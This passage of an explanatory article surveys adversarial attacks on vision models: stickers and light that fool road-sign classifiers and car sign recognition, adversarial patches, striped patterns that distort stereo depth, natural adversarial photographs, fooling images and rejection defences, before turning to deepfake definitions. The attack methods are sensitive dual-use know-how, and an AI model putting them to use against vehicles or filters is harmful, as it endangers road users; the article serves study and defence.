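The researchers tested black and white stickers on two sign classifiers they had built. LISA-CNN recognised 17 kinds of American road sign and was 91 percent accurate on unaltered images. GTSRB-CNN was trained on a German collection of road signs, with American stop signs in place of the German ones, and was 95.7 percent accurate. In the lab, the researchers photographed a stickered stop sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. LISA-CNN labelled it "Speed Limit 45" from all 15, and GTSRB-CNN labelled it "Speed Limit 80" from 12. They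 also filmed the sign from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour. LISA-CNN gave the chosen wrong label in 84.8 percent of the sampled frames, and GTSRB-CNN did so in 87.5 percent.

Some of these attacks only narrowly succeeded. From 5 feet away at an angle of 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31. The researchers also had white-box access and cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. With less careful cropping, LISA-CNN gave the chosen label about 70 percent of the time and GTSRB-CNN about 60 percent, though both still misclassified the sign in at least 90 percent of cases.

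A moving car works from uncropped pictures, so it needs a detector, a program that finds objects in a picture and labels each one. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection within months. Eykholt and colleagues replied that their attack targeted classifiers, and that an improved version had since fooled a detector called YOLO.

### A sticker beside the object

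Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, placed a printed sticker next to an object without altering the object itself. They searched for a sticker design that worked on average across different photographs, positions, sizes and rotations, so an attacker doesn't need to know what else will be in the scene. The network VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table as "banana" with 97 percent confidence. When they put the sticker on the table, the network classified the scene as "toaster" with 99 percent confidence.

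Brown and colleagues think the attack exploits the way classification tasks work. A photograph may show several things but has only one correct label, so the network learns to pick the most prominent object, and the sticker is more prominent to the network than any real object. In support of this, they found that pasting in an ordinary picture of a toaster fooled the networks much less often than the sticker did. They expected a detector, which labels objects separately, to report a toaster and still find everything else.

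The sticker transfers less well. It had some effect on a phone app whose internals the researchers didn't know, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They hadn't adjusted its colours for printing, which may partly explain the weak effect.

A perturbation budget of 8/255 doesn't describe this attack, because each pixel inside the sticker can take any value and the pixels outside it don't change. A network could therefore have high robust accuracy within that budget and still be fooled by the sticker. Brown and colleagues argue that an attacker may not need to hide the change, because many systems run without a person checking each picture, and someone who notices the sticker may take it for art.

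### Tests on cars that people can buy

All these attacks worked best on networks that the researchers could inspect. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes what it claims was the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. The attack used altered speed-limit signs made without access to the car's software. Success on one car shows that such an attack is possible, but not how many other cars it would fool.

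Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. Two of the cars displayed recognised stop signs and three displayed recognised speed limits, giving five functions to attack. The team reproduced three published attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and made stickers for each using two surrogate detectors. The stickers were meant to stop the car from recognising the sign at all. The team tested each of the 30 combinations of attack, detector and function three times, driving at 5 miles per hour from about 50 metres away on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons.

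In 28 of the 30 combinations, the stickers never worked. The other two succeeded on all three runs, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. Neither method could hide a speed-limit sign from that car. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6 percent for transfer to other models. Three runs is a small sample, because an attack that works half the time would succeed on all three one time in eight. Still, the results make it unlikely that any of these attacks works reliably on most cars.

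Wang and colleagues found one likely obstacle. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These cars store a sign once they recognise it and clear it only after passing its position. To hide a sign from such a car, the stickers have to work at every moment when the car might recognise it. If there are ten such moments, and the stickers have an independent 90 percent chance of working at each, the chance that they work every time is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

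The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to register a sign that isn't there, because a single success is enough. An attack with a 10 percent chance of working at each of the ten moments has about a 65 percent chance of working at least once. When Wang and colleagues recalculated published results for hiding signs to account for this memory, some attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50 to 90 percent succeeded at most 6.6 percent of the time, even with white-box access.

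But memory can't be the whole explanation. The one car that didn't store signs resisted every attack, and the one car fooled by the stickers did store them. The cars' recognition software presumably differs in other ways that affect transfer. The team estimates that its findings cover at least 33.2 percent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems too high, because it counts all the cars sold by five brands, and the team tested one model from each of four.

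### Light, shadows and stripes

An attacker may be able to use light instead of a printed object. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) reviews several such attacks. One research group reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign with a round mirror, and a classifier labelled it as an 80 km/h sign. Another studied the effect of shadows on signs. An attack called GhostStripe uses flickering LEDs. Many cameras record a picture row by row, so a fast flicker leaves coloured stripes across it, while people looking at the sign see nothing unusual. Other researchers made reflective patches that affect sign recognition only at night, when the car's headlights shine on them.

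People can still read the sign in these cases, so the misreadings count as adversarial examples under the middle definition. The change is in the light that reaches the camera, and with GhostStripe it appears only in the recorded picture. Gupta and Passerone write that physical adversarial signs can "easily deceive" the vision systems of such vehicles, but the tests on commercial cars suggest that "easily" is too strong for printed stickers.

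Repeated patterns such as stripes can make a vehicle or robot misjudge how far away an obstacle is, according to a finding announced in September 2026 (University of Florida, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, 2026). This differs from the other cases here because the error is in the distance, not the label. The systems use two cameras side by side. They find the same point in both pictures and work out its distance from how far it has shifted between them, with a larger shift meaning a nearer point.

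Stripes are a problem because one stripe looks like the next. If the distance in metres for a pair of cameras is 120 divided by the shift in pixels, a point that shifts by 12 pixels is 10 metres away. If the stripes repeat every 4 pixels and the program matches a stripe with its neighbour, it may measure a shift of 16 pixels and put the point at 7.5 metres.

A team led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made an autonomous vehicle's perception system place part of the patterned vehicle closer than it was. The error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, in conventional matching algorithms and in learned models. Rampazzi points out that the error can also happen without an attacker, and a striped fence might be enough to cause it. Since algorithms that involve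 no learning fail in the same way, the result is better evidence about the difficulty of matching two pictures than about learned classifiers.

### Photographs that nobody altered

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected ordinary photographs that classifiers get wrong. Their collection, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs and covers 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. They chose labels for which a mistake would be glaring, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a candle, rather than understandable, such as confusing two similar breeds of terrier.

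The researchers downloaded photographs from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo, using the tags people had given them. Two versions of the network ResNet-50 then classified ten crops of each photograph. If either version got any crop right, or gave the correct label a confidence above 15 percent, the researchers discarded the photograph. They also limited how often any one confusion could appear, so that a few common mix-ups wouldn't dominate. Finally, they kept clear pictures that showed only one of the labelled objects. For dragonflies, they began with 81,413 photographs. The ResNet-50 test left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the researchers picked 80 of those by hand.

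Ordinary classifiers usually identify at least 90 percent of standard ImageNet photographs with these 200 labels correctly. DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the ImageNet-A photographs, got about 2 percent of them right. The researchers estimated human accuracy at about 90 percent, based on their own graduate students. The table gives some of their other results.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A (percent) |
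|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17 |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 1.68 |
| ResNet-152, a deeper version | 6.1 |
| ResNet-50, first trained on about 14 million photographs | 11.41 |
| ResNet-152 with a redesigned internal structure (Res2Net) | 22.4 |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2 |

The researchers kept only photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong, so the 2 percent doesn't mean that these networks fail on 98 percent of everyday photographs. A new copy of ResNet-50 is almost guaranteed to score low. The scores of other networks are more informative, because they show that networks of different designs share many of the same errors. But this selection puts networks that resemble ResNet-50 at a disadvantage, so part of the improvement down the table may come from making different mistakes rather than fewer.

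Some of the errors have visible causes. The classifiers had learned to connect snow with shovels, wood with nails and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. In successive pictures of one swimming alligator, the predicted label switched between cliff, lynx and fox squirrel.

Lau, Subramani and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Adversarial Objects*, did something similar for detectors. They gathered 7,934 unaltered images, containing 9,943 objects, that leading detectors mislabelled with high confidence. The usual measure for detectors is mean average precision, which reflects how accurately they locate and label objects. On this measure, EfficientDet-D7 scored 74.5 percent lower on these images than on the standard test set. Detectors that did better on the standard set didn't necessarily do better on this one.

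When Lau and colleagues looked for causes, they found that the detectors relied too much on local texture and made little use of the background. The classifiers' errors with snow and shovels come from relying too much on the background. Training may explain the difference, since a classifier learns one label for a whole picture, while a detector learns a label for the contents of a box.

These scores come from 2021 or earlier, so they don't show how models from 2025 and 2026 would do. Better designs and more training data had already raised accuracy in the table from about 2 percent to as much as 28 percent, so the newer models may not be as weak.

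### Chosen or made

Whether an unaltered photograph can be an adversarial example depends on the definition. Kilany and Mahfouz (2025), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, define an adversarial image as a "deliberately altered" version of an original, which excludes the unaltered photographs in ImageNet-A. They also list eyeglasses under physical spoofing, separately from adversarial perturbations. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the definition by intent and argue that people can choose real images adversarially. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) uses a more cautious phrase, "adversarially filtered examples", for the ImageNet-A photographs.

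There is a good case for counting unaltered photographs as adversarial examples. Projected gradient descent searches the images close to one photograph for one that a model gets wrong, and Hendrycks and colleagues searched 81,413 dragonfly photographs for similar errors when building ImageNet-A. Both are deliberate searches guided by a model's outputs, and both find pictures that people can label correctly but the model can't. An attacker trying to get a picture past a filter could use either. ImageNet-A therefore qualifies under the middle definition.

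However, the word "adversarial" describes how a picture was found, not anything in the picture. If a hiker takes the same dragonfly photograph and a phone mislabels it, that is an ordinary mistake. A filtered photograph also has no original to compare it with, so there is no perturbation to measure or limit, and a person has to confirm each label. The two kinds of search reveal different weaknesses, and a network that resists one kind of example may do no better on the other. Adversarial training, which makes networks less sensitive to tiny changes, didn't help on ImageNet-A, where accuracy fell from 2.17 to 1.68 percent.

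Hendrycks and colleagues made a second collection, ImageNet-O, that fits the definition less well. It has 2,000 photographs of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 labels that ResNet-50 nevertheless labelled with high confidence. One shows a Tyrannosaurus rex, for which the nearest label is "triceratops". As with a pickup truck and CIFAR-10's labels, no available label is correct, so only low confidence could indicate the problem. ResNet-50's confidence was no better than chance at separating these photographs from ordinary ones, and the other networks tested did only a little better.

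## How do adversarial examples differ from images that make no sense to anyone?

An adversarial example shows something that people can recognize but the classifier gets wrong, as when it labels a Tyrannosaurus "triceratops". In a nonsense image, such as static or a pattern of stripes, people see no object at all, yet a classifier can label it just as confidently. Since no label would be right, the error is in giving one with confidence.

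Goodfellow, in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, uses "adversarial example" only for slightly altered real examples, and "rubbish class examples" for inputs that a model confidently assigns to a class although they belong to none. Other writers use "adversarial example" for both, since both are unusual inputs that someone searched for to make a network err. The definition by intent allows this broader usage, but below, "adversarial example" has the narrower meaning from the middle definition.

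The choice of words matters because the two faults need different measurements. Robust accuracy requires a correct label for every image, so researchers can't compute it for nonsense images. They instead report the classifier's confidence, or how often it passes some threshold. An ideal classifier would label the altered panda "panda", but given static and ten possible labels, it would assign each label a confidence of about 0.1.

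### Images bred for high confidence

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made nonsense images with an evolutionary algorithm, a search that alters images at random and keeps the ones that score best. Their program stored the best image found so far for each label. At each step it altered a copy of a stored image and ran the network on the result. If the network gave the new image a higher confidence for any label than it had given that label's stored image, the new image replaced the stored one. The search uses only the network's confidences, so it doesn't need white-box access.

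The researchers encoded the images in two ways. With direct encoding, each pixel value starts at random and changes independently of the others. With indirect encoding, a small network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so one change to the network can affect the whole picture. The network combines functions such as sine waves and bell curves, which produce stripes, repetition and symmetry. Users of the website Picbreeder had already bred recognisable pictures with the indirect encoding by selecting the ones they liked. Nguyen and colleagues hoped that their search would also produce recognisable pictures.

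They tested LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, and AlexNet, which has 1,000 labels for photographs.

| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | direct | 200 | 99.99 |
| LeNet | indirect | 200 | 99.99 |
| AlexNet | direct | 20,000 | 21.59 |
| AlexNet | indirect | 5,000 | 88.11 |

The directly encoded images looked like static, and the indirectly encoded ones looked like abstract patterns. The researchers judged that people who hadn't been told the label wouldn't guess it. Direct encoding mostly failed on AlexNet, but for 45 labels it still produced images that the network classified with at least 99 percent confidence.

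The *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015) gives AlexNet's confidence on 50,000 real photographs for comparison. The median was 60.3 percent overall and 86.7 percent for the photographs it labelled correctly. A confidence threshold high enough to reject half of the indirect images would therefore reject more than half of the correctly labelled photographs.

Many of the patterns contain something associated with their label. The "starfish" image has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" image has red stitching on white. The search only has to produce features that separate one label from the others, not everything a picture of the object would normally show. Many patterns also repeat the same element, and removing some copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks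 learn local parts more than the overall structure of objects.

The search did worst on cats and dogs, which have many labels in ImageNet. The researchers suggest that AlexNet may have learned these animals better because it was trained on more pictures of them. Another explanation is that a pattern that raises the score for one breed of spaniel probably raises the scores for similar breeds too. Softmax makes the confidences add up to 1, so higher scores for similar breeds reduce the confidence in any one of them.

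Some nonsense images evolved to fool one network also fool another. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to 64.4 percent of the images evolved on one of them, though both had a confidence of at least 99 percent on only 6.1 percent of the images. AlexNet gave the intended label to 20.7 percent of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, a network of a different design, compared with the 0.1 percent expected from guessing among 1,000 labels. When the search used the average confidence of three networks, it still found images with at least 90 percent confidence for 231 labels.

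### Retraining on nonsense images

Adding a label for nonsense images didn't stop the search from finding new ones. Nguyen and colleagues put the bred images into the training set under an extra label, trained a new network and ran the search again. They did this repeatedly with LeNet, adding new images each time. Median confidence in the newly bred images fell to 72.52 percent for the fourth network, but was back at 97.55 percent for the fifth and 99.15 percent for the fifteenth. By then about a quarter of the training images were nonsense. The networks still classified real digits about as well as before.

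The result was different for AlexNet. After one round of retraining with 9,000 nonsense images, about seven times the number of images for an ordinary label, the median confidence fell from 88.1 to 11.7 percent. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that patterns from the indirect encoding are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits.

The retrained AlexNet may have learned to recognise the encoding's style rather than nonsense in general. It labelled 45 of 70 Picbreeder pictures as nonsense, although people can see what they show. The network's lower confidence is an improvement against this search, but we can't infer from it how the network would respond to nonsense made in another way.

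### Random noise

Nonsense images can also be made from random noise, without thousands of generations of breeding. In an appendix to their 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues ran classifiers on such noise and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any label a confidence above 0.5. They drew each pixel value from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. For the digit classifiers, many of these values are outside the normal range of 0 to 1, so the inputs are more extreme than static in an ordinary image file.

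| Classifier | Errors on noise (percent) | Average confidence when wrong (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network, digits | 98.35 | 92.8 |
| Same network with a separate yes-or-no output per label | 68 | 87.9 |
| Softmax classifier with no hidden layers, digits | 59.8 | 70.8 |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 93.4 | 84.4 |
| Radial basis function network, digits | 0 | none |

The CIFAR-10 network labelled about half of the noise images "frog", and none of its false positives were labelled airplane, automobile, horse, ship or truck. To get a chosen label, the researchers moved each noise image one step along the gradient of the network's confidence in that label. This succeeded 75.3 percent of the time on average across CIFAR-10's ten labels, and 24.7 percent of the time for "airplane", the hardest. They conclude that the patterns in Nguyen and colleagues' images come from the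 search method, and that an image doesn't need such structure to fool a network.

Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a maxout network on random noise until it made no errors on that kind of noise. Changing a noise image by a single gradient step could still fool it. This resembles the LeNet result, where each retrained network classified the old nonsense images correctly but failed on new ones made to fool it.

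### Why the confidence is so high

A classifier with no label for "none of these" has to give some answer, but not a *confident* one, because it could spread its confidence evenly over the labels. A network with a separate yes-or-no output for each label can reject them all. In the table of noise results, giving the maxout network such outputs reduced its errors from 98.35 to 68 percent, so the missing option explains some of the errors but not most of them.

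Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that high confidence far from the data follows from how common networks compute their scores. A ReLU network, whose layers replace negative numbers with zero, divides the space of inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within each region, every score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant.

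Take any input x and multiply all its values by a growing number α. The inputs αx lie on a straight line going outwards. A straight line can't leave one of these regions and come back to it, because the regions have no dents. With only finitely many regions to cross, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, the score for label k is:

score of k at αx = α · (vₖ·x) + aₖ

Here vₖ holds the weights for label k in that region and aₖ is the constant. The score of the label with the largest vₖ·x grows fastest, so its lead over every other label grows in proportion to α. Softmax depends on these differences, so the confidence in that label approaches 1. Under the mild condition that no two labels have identical weights in the region, the proof holds for almost every starting input.

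The toy classifier from the first section behaves this way too. Its confidence in "chicken" is 0.69 for the original four-pixel image. Doubling the pixel values raises it to 0.87, and multiplying them by five raises it to 0.994, though the image is no more like a chicken than before.

Pixel values in an image file can't grow without limit, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore tested random noise, looking for the smallest factor they could multiply it by to get 99.9 percent confidence. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8.1, which puts most of the pixel values out of range. They then lowered every value above the maximum to the maximum, which made the images valid again. The network's confidence was still above 95 percent for 99.9 percent of these images.

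A radial basis function network instead computes its scores from how close the input is to stored points, and the scores fade as the input moves away from all of them. Hein and colleagues proved that, far from the training data, its confidence is spread almost evenly across the labels. This is consistent with Goodfellow and colleagues' test, in which it made no errors on noise. So a classifier can learn from examples without being highly confident on nonsense. But Goodfellow and colleagues found that these networks generalise poorly, and when they tried to train deep versions that resisted small perturbations, the networks had high error even on the training images.

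### Nonsense that matches a real photograph

Nguyen and colleagues searched for the highest confidence they could get, and Hein and colleagues' proof concerns extreme inputs. A network can also respond to nonsense as it does to an ordinary photograph. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made such images in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Vision scientists call two physically different stimuli metamers if they look identical to people, such as two mixtures of light that produce the same colour. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activity in a network as a particular natural image does.

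To make one, the researchers chose a photograph and a layer of the network, and recorded the layer's outputs for that photograph. They then started from white noise and used the gradient to change its pixels until the layer's outputs nearly matched the recorded ones. If the match at one layer is close, the later layers' outputs and the label match too. They kept an image only if the match was much closer than the match between random pairs of training images and the network gave it the same label as the photograph.

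They did this for ten vision networks and asked people to sort the results into 16 categories. People could usually recognise metamers made at early layers. For the latest layers, people did little better than chance (about 6 percent), and many of the images looked like noise. The same thing happened with two networks trained to recognise spoken words. It also happened with networks trained without labels, so labelled training isn't the only cause.

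A network has to discard some information to be useful, since a dog is still a dog in different light or from another angle. A weighted-sum classifier with ten scores and 3,072 pixel values has at least 3,062 independent directions in which the image can change without affecting any score. The metamers show that deep networks also discard information that people need to recognise the object. Feather and colleagues found that people recognised a network's metamers better when other networks did too. This suggests that much of what each network discards is specific to that network and not required by the task.

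### How many images get the same label?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied all the images to which a network confidently gives a particular label. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the label. For an image with D pixel values and a label c, they define it as:

PM(c) = all x with values between 0 and 1 for which the confidence in c is above 0.9

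The set is too big to list, so the researchers sampled it. Each sample starts as random noise, with every value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The program then changes the image much as projected gradient descent does in a targeted attack, but without a perturbation budget, and stops when the confidence in c passes 0.9.

They then estimated how many dimensions the samples occupy. Their main measure, the participation ratio, uses the variance of the samples along each of their principal directions, λ₁ to λ_D:

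participation ratio = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

If samples vary equally in three directions, the ratio is 3. If the variances are 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36/18, or 2, because most of the variation is in one direction. A second estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which tend to be almost equal when there are many dimensions. This estimate is too low when the dimension is high, so the researchers treat it as a lower bound.

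For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78 percent clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs with a given label. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network's images and about 20 for the photographs. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

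Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, which explains the "exponential" in the title. If each dimension allowed only two choices, 20 dimensions would give about a million possible images, and 3,060 dimensions would give a 922-digit number of them. Nearly all the images the network confidently labels "cat" would then be ones nobody would call a cat, and the samples do look like noise.

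However, these dimensions describe how widely the samples spread, and are not dimensions in the strict geometric sense. Any image with a confidence safely above 0.9 stays above it after any tiny change, so geometrically the set has all 3,072 dimensions for every network, robust or not. The same is true of the images people see as cats, because people still see a cat after a tiny change to any pixel. The comparison is also uneven, because the network's samples start from noise that already varies in every direction, while the human side contains only ordinary photographs, without the drawings and noisy pictures that people would also recognise. The gap between 10 and 3,060 therefore shows that a network's "cat" images turn up almost everywhere near noise, but it isn't an exact measure of how much people and networks disagree.

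### A prompt that means nothing

Salvatore and colleagues found the same spread in CLIP, a model that learned from pictures paired with text. CLIP turns an image and a piece of text into two lists of numbers and measures their similarity, which can be at most 1. Photographs usually have a similarity of about 0.3 to a simple description such as "an image of a cat", and white noise about 0.25. The researchers searched for images with a similarity of at least 0.6.

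With images of 224 by 224 pixels, the participation ratio was over 135,000 out of 150,528 for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom", compared with about 20 for real photographs of those scenes. When the researchers replaced the description with random typing, the result was statistically indistinguishable from those for real descriptions, and the images looked like noise in every case. No photograph matches the random typing, so a text's meaning seems to have little effect on how many noise-like images CLIP matches to it. The search required a higher similarity than real photographs normally reach, so these results are weaker evidence about the scores CLIP gives to pictures in everyday use.

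### From nonsense images to adversarial examples

If the images that a network labels "cat" are spread through nearly all of image space, then any image has one of them close by. A short search that starts from static will end at a nonsense image the network labels "cat", while a search in the same network that starts from a photograph of a dog will end at an adversarial example after a similarly short distance. Salvatore and colleagues argue that this spread is why adversarial examples exist.

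They illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose the images with one label form an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that extends in d of the D dimensions. Its centre c and a starting image x are both random points with values between 0 and 1. In each dimension, the squared difference between two such points averages 1/6. The ellipsoid can cover the distance in its own d dimensions if it is big enough, but not in the other D − d. The expected squared distance from x to the ellipsoid is approximately:

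(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

R is a kind of average radius. With D = 3,072, the first term is about 509 when d is 20 and 2 when d is 3,060. The second term is the part that the ellipsoid is too small to cover. In the researchers' simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions to about 50 for those with all 3,072. The average squared distance between two random images is 512.

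A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the largest Euclidean change that a budget of 8/255 allows on CIFAR-10. So the model shows why more dimensions bring the set closer, but it doesn't by itself produce changes as small as those in real attacks.

Salvatore and colleagues tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, with robust accuracies from zero to above 70 percent at a budget of 8/255. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets. The squared distance from random noise was near zero for the highest-dimensional sets and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. Distances from real photographs were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern. Networks trained on ImageNet showed similar trends.

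Even the most robust networks had an average participation ratio of about 250, far above the 10 for photographs. Most of their samples looked like noise, but a few were recognisable. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71.07 percent, the samples for "horse", "dog" and "deer" looked like those animals and had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. A network with a robust accuracy of 43.21 percent produced no recognisable samples, and all its ratios were above 1,300.

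A correlation across 18 networks can't show that the lower dimension causes the robustness. Adversarial training, the dominant defence, could produce both separately. The networks also share methods and training images, so they amount to fewer than 18 independent tests. None of them was trained specifically to reduce the dimension. A better test would be to train some networks that way and check whether their robust accuracy rises.

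The fixed confidence threshold of 90 percent is another problem. The robust networks typically have a confidence of only 60 to 70 percent on photographs they label correctly, while standard networks often have 95 percent or more. The search therefore has to go further to reach the threshold on a robust network, which may explain part of the link between robustness and distance. The link is also partly built in, because a network can't have high robust accuracy if a tiny change moves most photographs into another label's set. The researchers left out networks that hide their gradients, since those would have made the sampling much slower.

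Feather and colleagues found that some changes to a network made its metamers more recognisable to people without making the network more robust. Matching what people see and resisting small perturbations may therefore be different properties, even if they occur together in many networks. The recognisable samples are still evidence for Salvatore and colleagues' view, because nobody trained those networks to draw animals from noise.

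### Rejecting unfamiliar images

A classifier that is allowed to refuse to answer could avoid labelling nonsense images. Refusing is the correct response to a nonsense image, but only second best for an adversarial example, because people can give the right answer. Goodfellow points out that a spammer would still benefit from messages that the filter refuses to classify.

The simplest method is to reject any image for which the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes this as the final step in Hein and colleagues' method. A threshold isn't enough on its own because, as they proved, an ordinary ReLU network's confidence can be close to 1 on inputs far from its training data. Rescaling the scores before softmax doesn't remove the problem, so Hein and colleagues changed how the network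 is trained.

In one version, half of each training batch was noise, and the network learned to spread its confidence evenly over the labels for those images. A stronger version applied adversarial training to the noise. It changed each pixel value by up to 0.3 to find the input near each noise image that produced the highest confidence, then trained the network on that input instead. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images hardly changed, at 91.1 percent with ordinary training and 91.6 percent with the stronger version.

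The table shows how many unsuitable inputs still got through when the threshold was set to accept 95 percent of real CIFAR-10 test images.

| Input | Ordinary training | Training on noise | Training on worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 81.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Noise altered to raise the confidence | 100.0 | 98.3 | 0.8 |
| Photographs of house numbers | 78.3 | 14.6 | 11.8 |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100, with other labels | 71.5 | 72.0 | 71.1 |
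| Adversarial examples made from test images | 100.0 | 100.0 | 59.0 |

As Goodfellow and colleagues had found, training on noise taught the classifier to reject ordinary noise but not noise that someone had searched for. The stronger version rejected both. It also rejected some adversarial examples, although it had never trained on any. Neither version helped with CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble CIFAR-10's but show other kinds of object, so rejecting noise is evidently much easier than rejecting a clear photograph of something outside the classifier's categories.

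Another approach is to use a model to estimate how likely an image is to occur, and reject the unlikely ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggested this in 2014, when such models couldn't yet handle images as large as ImageNet's. In 2018, Hein and colleagues cited reports of models that assigned high probabilities to images from outside their training data.

Hein and colleagues' networks were small by current standards, and their figures don't show how well newer rejection methods work. Salvatore and colleagues' 2026 experiments indirectly test a plain confidence threshold on more recent networks. Every sample they collected on CIFAR-10 had a confidence above 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted all of them. They found such samples for all but two combinations of network and label. On the robust networks, the same threshold would reject many ordinary photographs that the network labels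 correctly, because its confidence in those is usually only 0.6 to 0.7.

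## How do adversarial examples differ from deepfakes?

Adversarial examples and nonsense images both exploit the way a classifier computes its answer and, unlike deepfakes, don't have to mislead people. A deepfake can mislead people even if no image classifier is involved. Adversarial examples and deepfakes are easy to confuse because both involve neural networks and a well-known method for making deepfakes has "adversarial" in its name.

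### A Reddit username

The "deep" in "deepfake" comes from "deep learning", the training of networks with many layers. The entry *deepfake* (Wordorigins, 2026) traces the word to the screen name of a Reddit user who in 2017 posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces in place of the performers'. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2025) dates the word's first appearance to November 2017. The journalist Samantha Cole reported on the videos for Vice on 11 December, and by late January she was using "deepfake" as an ordinary noun. By then, other Reddit users had released FakeApp, a simple program for making such videos (VICE, *Deepfakes Were Created as a Way to Own Women's Bodies*).

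The meaning of "deepfake" soon widened, and in February 2018 a post on the legal blog Lawfare used the word for any manipulated sound, image or video that impersonates someone or makes them appear to have done something. People who wanted a term without the bad associations turned to "synthetic media" (Arthur and Schwartz, 2026, *Repurposing Image Diffusion Models for Adversarial Synthetic Structured Data*). That term also covers images that aren't meant to mislead anyone, such as the chest X-rays researchers generate to give a medical classifier more training images.

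### What counts as a deepfake

Liu and colleagues reviewed 826 peer-reviewed papers on deepfakes from 2017 to 2025 and found an explicit or implied definition in 659. Of those, 624 (94.7 percent) discussed deceptive intent and 110 (16.7 percent) discussed non-deceptive uses, so at least 75 discussed both. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, sorted the papers, and the researchers checked 120 by hand because the model's reasoning didn't match its answer. They counted a paper under every kind of deepfake it discussed, so the 94.7 percent reflects what researchers write about at least as much as what their definitions require.

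Article 3(60) of the European Union's AI Act defines a deepfake as an image, audio recording or video that AI has generated or altered, that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events, and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) published guidelines on how to apply this definition.

The Commission's reading doesn't require intent to deceive. Under it, a company that makes a realistic video of its chief executive congratulating the staff has made a deepfake, even if it meant no harm. Arthur and Schwartz reserve the word for material that somebody directs at people to mislead them. Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, require only that the result is plausible enough to create a false impression of who did what, when or where, and that AI substantially helped to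 make it. Definitions of adversarial examples differ over intent in the same way.

Definitions also differ on whether an image of an invented person can be a deepfake. In Liu and colleagues' review, 95.3 percent of the papers with definitions discussed transferring one person's identity to another, and only 5.9 percent discussed wholly invented people. The AI Act's word "existing" seems to exclude invented people, but the Commission includes anyone or anything that could plausibly exist. Under that reading, a realistic portrait of an invented person can be a deepfake, but an image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower can't. The Commission reasons that invented people can deceive viewers just as well. That makes sense as policy, but it stretches the word "existing", and a court might read it more narrowly.

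Light editing is harder to classify. Gazis and colleagues describe a scale that runs from cropping and colour changes, through removing objects and retouching faces, to inventing words and deeds. The Commission usually excludes colour correction, noise reduction and the removal of a passer-by, but says that substantial changes to the background of a news photograph may count as a deepfake. Gazis and colleagues give the example of a digitally thinned crowd, which misleads viewers about how many people came even though nobody's face has changed.

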